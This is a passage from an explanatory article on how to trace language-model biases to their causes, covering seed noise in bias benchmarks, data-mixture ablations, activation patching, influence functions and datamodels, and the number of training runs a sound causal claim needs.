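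Much of that contrast may only reflect the size of the categories. Physical appearance has 72 of the benchmark's 1,677 sentence pairs, so its spread of 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs. If chance decided each pair independently, the spread would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, and physical appearance would vary about 4.8 times as much as the total. The actual figure was 4.9. But disability scores varied by only 12.31 points, even though that category is smaller, with 65 pairs.

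Two unusual runs, seeds 3 and 4, also widened the overall range from 2.02 points to 3.94. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified them as outliers whose loss spiked during training, and they have the two lowest CrowS-Pairs totals. The PolyPythias paper attributes the large variance in its own bias measurements to unreliable benchmarks, not to real differences between models.

Comparing models trained on different data mixtures is the most direct test of whether pretraining text causes these biases. The models came from the DataDecide suite, and each had a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Removing code from one corpus changed the overall CrowS-Pairs score by less than one point, as did removing both mathematics and code, removing Reddit, or removing a set of instructions. Removing Reddit moved the race scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet in opposite directions. When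 two corpora were mixed in different proportions, the StereoSet score neither rose nor fell steadily.

The inconsistency in these results is about what noise would produce. The ten Pythia seeds had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs, so two runs on identical data would differ by more than one point over half the time. Each data mixture had only one run, and all the removals were compared with the same model. An unusually low score in that one model could explain why every removal raised the score for physical appearance.

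One larger difference is probably real. Training on a heavily filtered version of the DCLM corpus gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 52.0%, compared with 59.2% for the standard version. That gap is about four times the typical difference between two runs, if the billion-weight models are as noisy as the smaller Pythia ones. So data may still matter, even though removing sources showed no consistent effects.

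In activation patching, the researchers added noise to the words naming a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activation at one position in one layer. If the preference was 0.10 before the noise, 0.02 with it and 0.08 after the restoration, that activation recovered 75% of the lost preference. The important positions and layers were nearly the same before and after post-training, and activations from one version generally worked when patched into the other. This similarity is not surprising, because post-training had hardly changed the models' weights. The method finds where a preference is computed but doesn't identify the training examples that produced it.

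Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, because ordinary post-training left these models' biases mostly intact. But their evidence doesn't cover post-training designed to remove the biases.

### From an output back to training examples

Data attribution estimates how a particular output would change if a particular training example were missing, rather than comparing whole datasets. Retraining the model without each example in turn would measure this directly, but a billion examples would require a billion training runs.

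Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. Suppose training has found the weights $\hat w$ that minimise the average loss, and we give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves, and a measured output $f$ moves with it at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat w)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat w)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The last factor is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly the other examples resist, and $\nabla f$ converts the movement into a change in the output. Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$.

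To check the formula, suppose the model is a single number, fitted by half the squared error to nine 0s and one 10. The best fit is the average, 1, and $H$ is 1. The slope of the loss on the 10 is $1 - 10 = -9$, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the fit by −0.9. The true change is −1. The formula is slightly off because it extrapolates along a straight line.

Neural networks violate the assumptions much more seriously. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and there are many minima. $H$ is also very large because it has a row for every weight. Koh and Liang adapted influence functions to neural networks in 2017. In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation to $H$ to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion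 weights. Retraining models that large to check the estimates is hardly practical.

Another approach, called datamodels, does retrain the model. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, trained a very large number of small image classifiers on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's output from which examples were in its training subset. This suggests a good way to test any attribution method, which is to use it to predict the outputs for new random subsets, retrain on those subsets, and measure how well the predictions correlate with the actual outputs.

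By that test, most methods that need little enough compute for large networks have made predictions that correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, differentiates through the entire training run, and its predictions correlated almost perfectly with retraining in their experiments. It needs a separate calculation for each output it explains. It also holds the random choices of training fixed, so its answer applies to one run, and other examples might have been important with another seed.

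Even perfect estimates of each example's influence can miss a cause. Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach a model a stereotype. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both removes the stereotype. This is another interaction, this time between documents, and adding up their individual influences can't reveal it. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a stereotype is spread over millions of sentences.

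Data attribution also holds the architecture and training procedure fixed. For architecture B in the two-by-two table, it could divide the 35-point effect of changing datasets among the examples, but it would not show that the same change adds only 10 points with architecture A.

Methods that rank documents by similarity or internal activity take less compute, but they need particular caution. Vetter and colleagues found that their top-ranked web documents didn't reliably misalign models.

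### What a sound attribution needs

To make a causal claim about a learned bias, researchers need to state which factor changed, what it changed from, and what stayed fixed. To claim that data matter more than architecture, they have to train each of several architectures on each of several datasets and report how the two factors interact.

Tracing a bias to its cause also requires enough runs. With a standard deviation of 1.21 points, detecting a true one-point difference between two data mixtures with 80% probability takes about 23 runs of each. Detecting a one-point interaction takes twice as many runs in every cell of the table. Few groups can afford that many runs of large models, so most should look for large effects or use less noisy benchmarks.

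If the data differ because of random sampling, the sampling needs repeating too. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) separately reports the variation caused by the training seed and by the choice of documents, for models trained on random selections from a web corpus. At 1.3 billion weights, the seed caused more variation than the documents (standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.26). At 3.3 billion, the documents caused more (0.45, compared with 0.09 for the seed), although each figure comes from only three runs.

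Changing a suspected cause in both directions gives stronger evidence than removing it once. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tests whether a model learns to avoid a sentence pattern because it keeps seeing an alternative. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on data that amplified, weakened or reversed the relevant pattern, and on control data, with five seeds each. The preference score changed by an average of +0.73 with the amplified data, −0.43 with the weakened data, −0.29 with the reversed data and +0.03 with the control data. The changes went in the predicted direction in every seed. Because the conditions varied the amount of evidence for the pattern, it is much harder to attribute the result to fine-tuning in general.

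The choice of test matters as much as the choice of intervention. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models trained first on artificial strings of brackets did better on ordinary language tasks, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect varied by seed from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher who ran only that test with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit.

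Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, they converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. An estimate of seed noise from a small model could therefore be too high for a large one, so any attribution that relies on that estimate needs at least a few repeated runs at the larger size.
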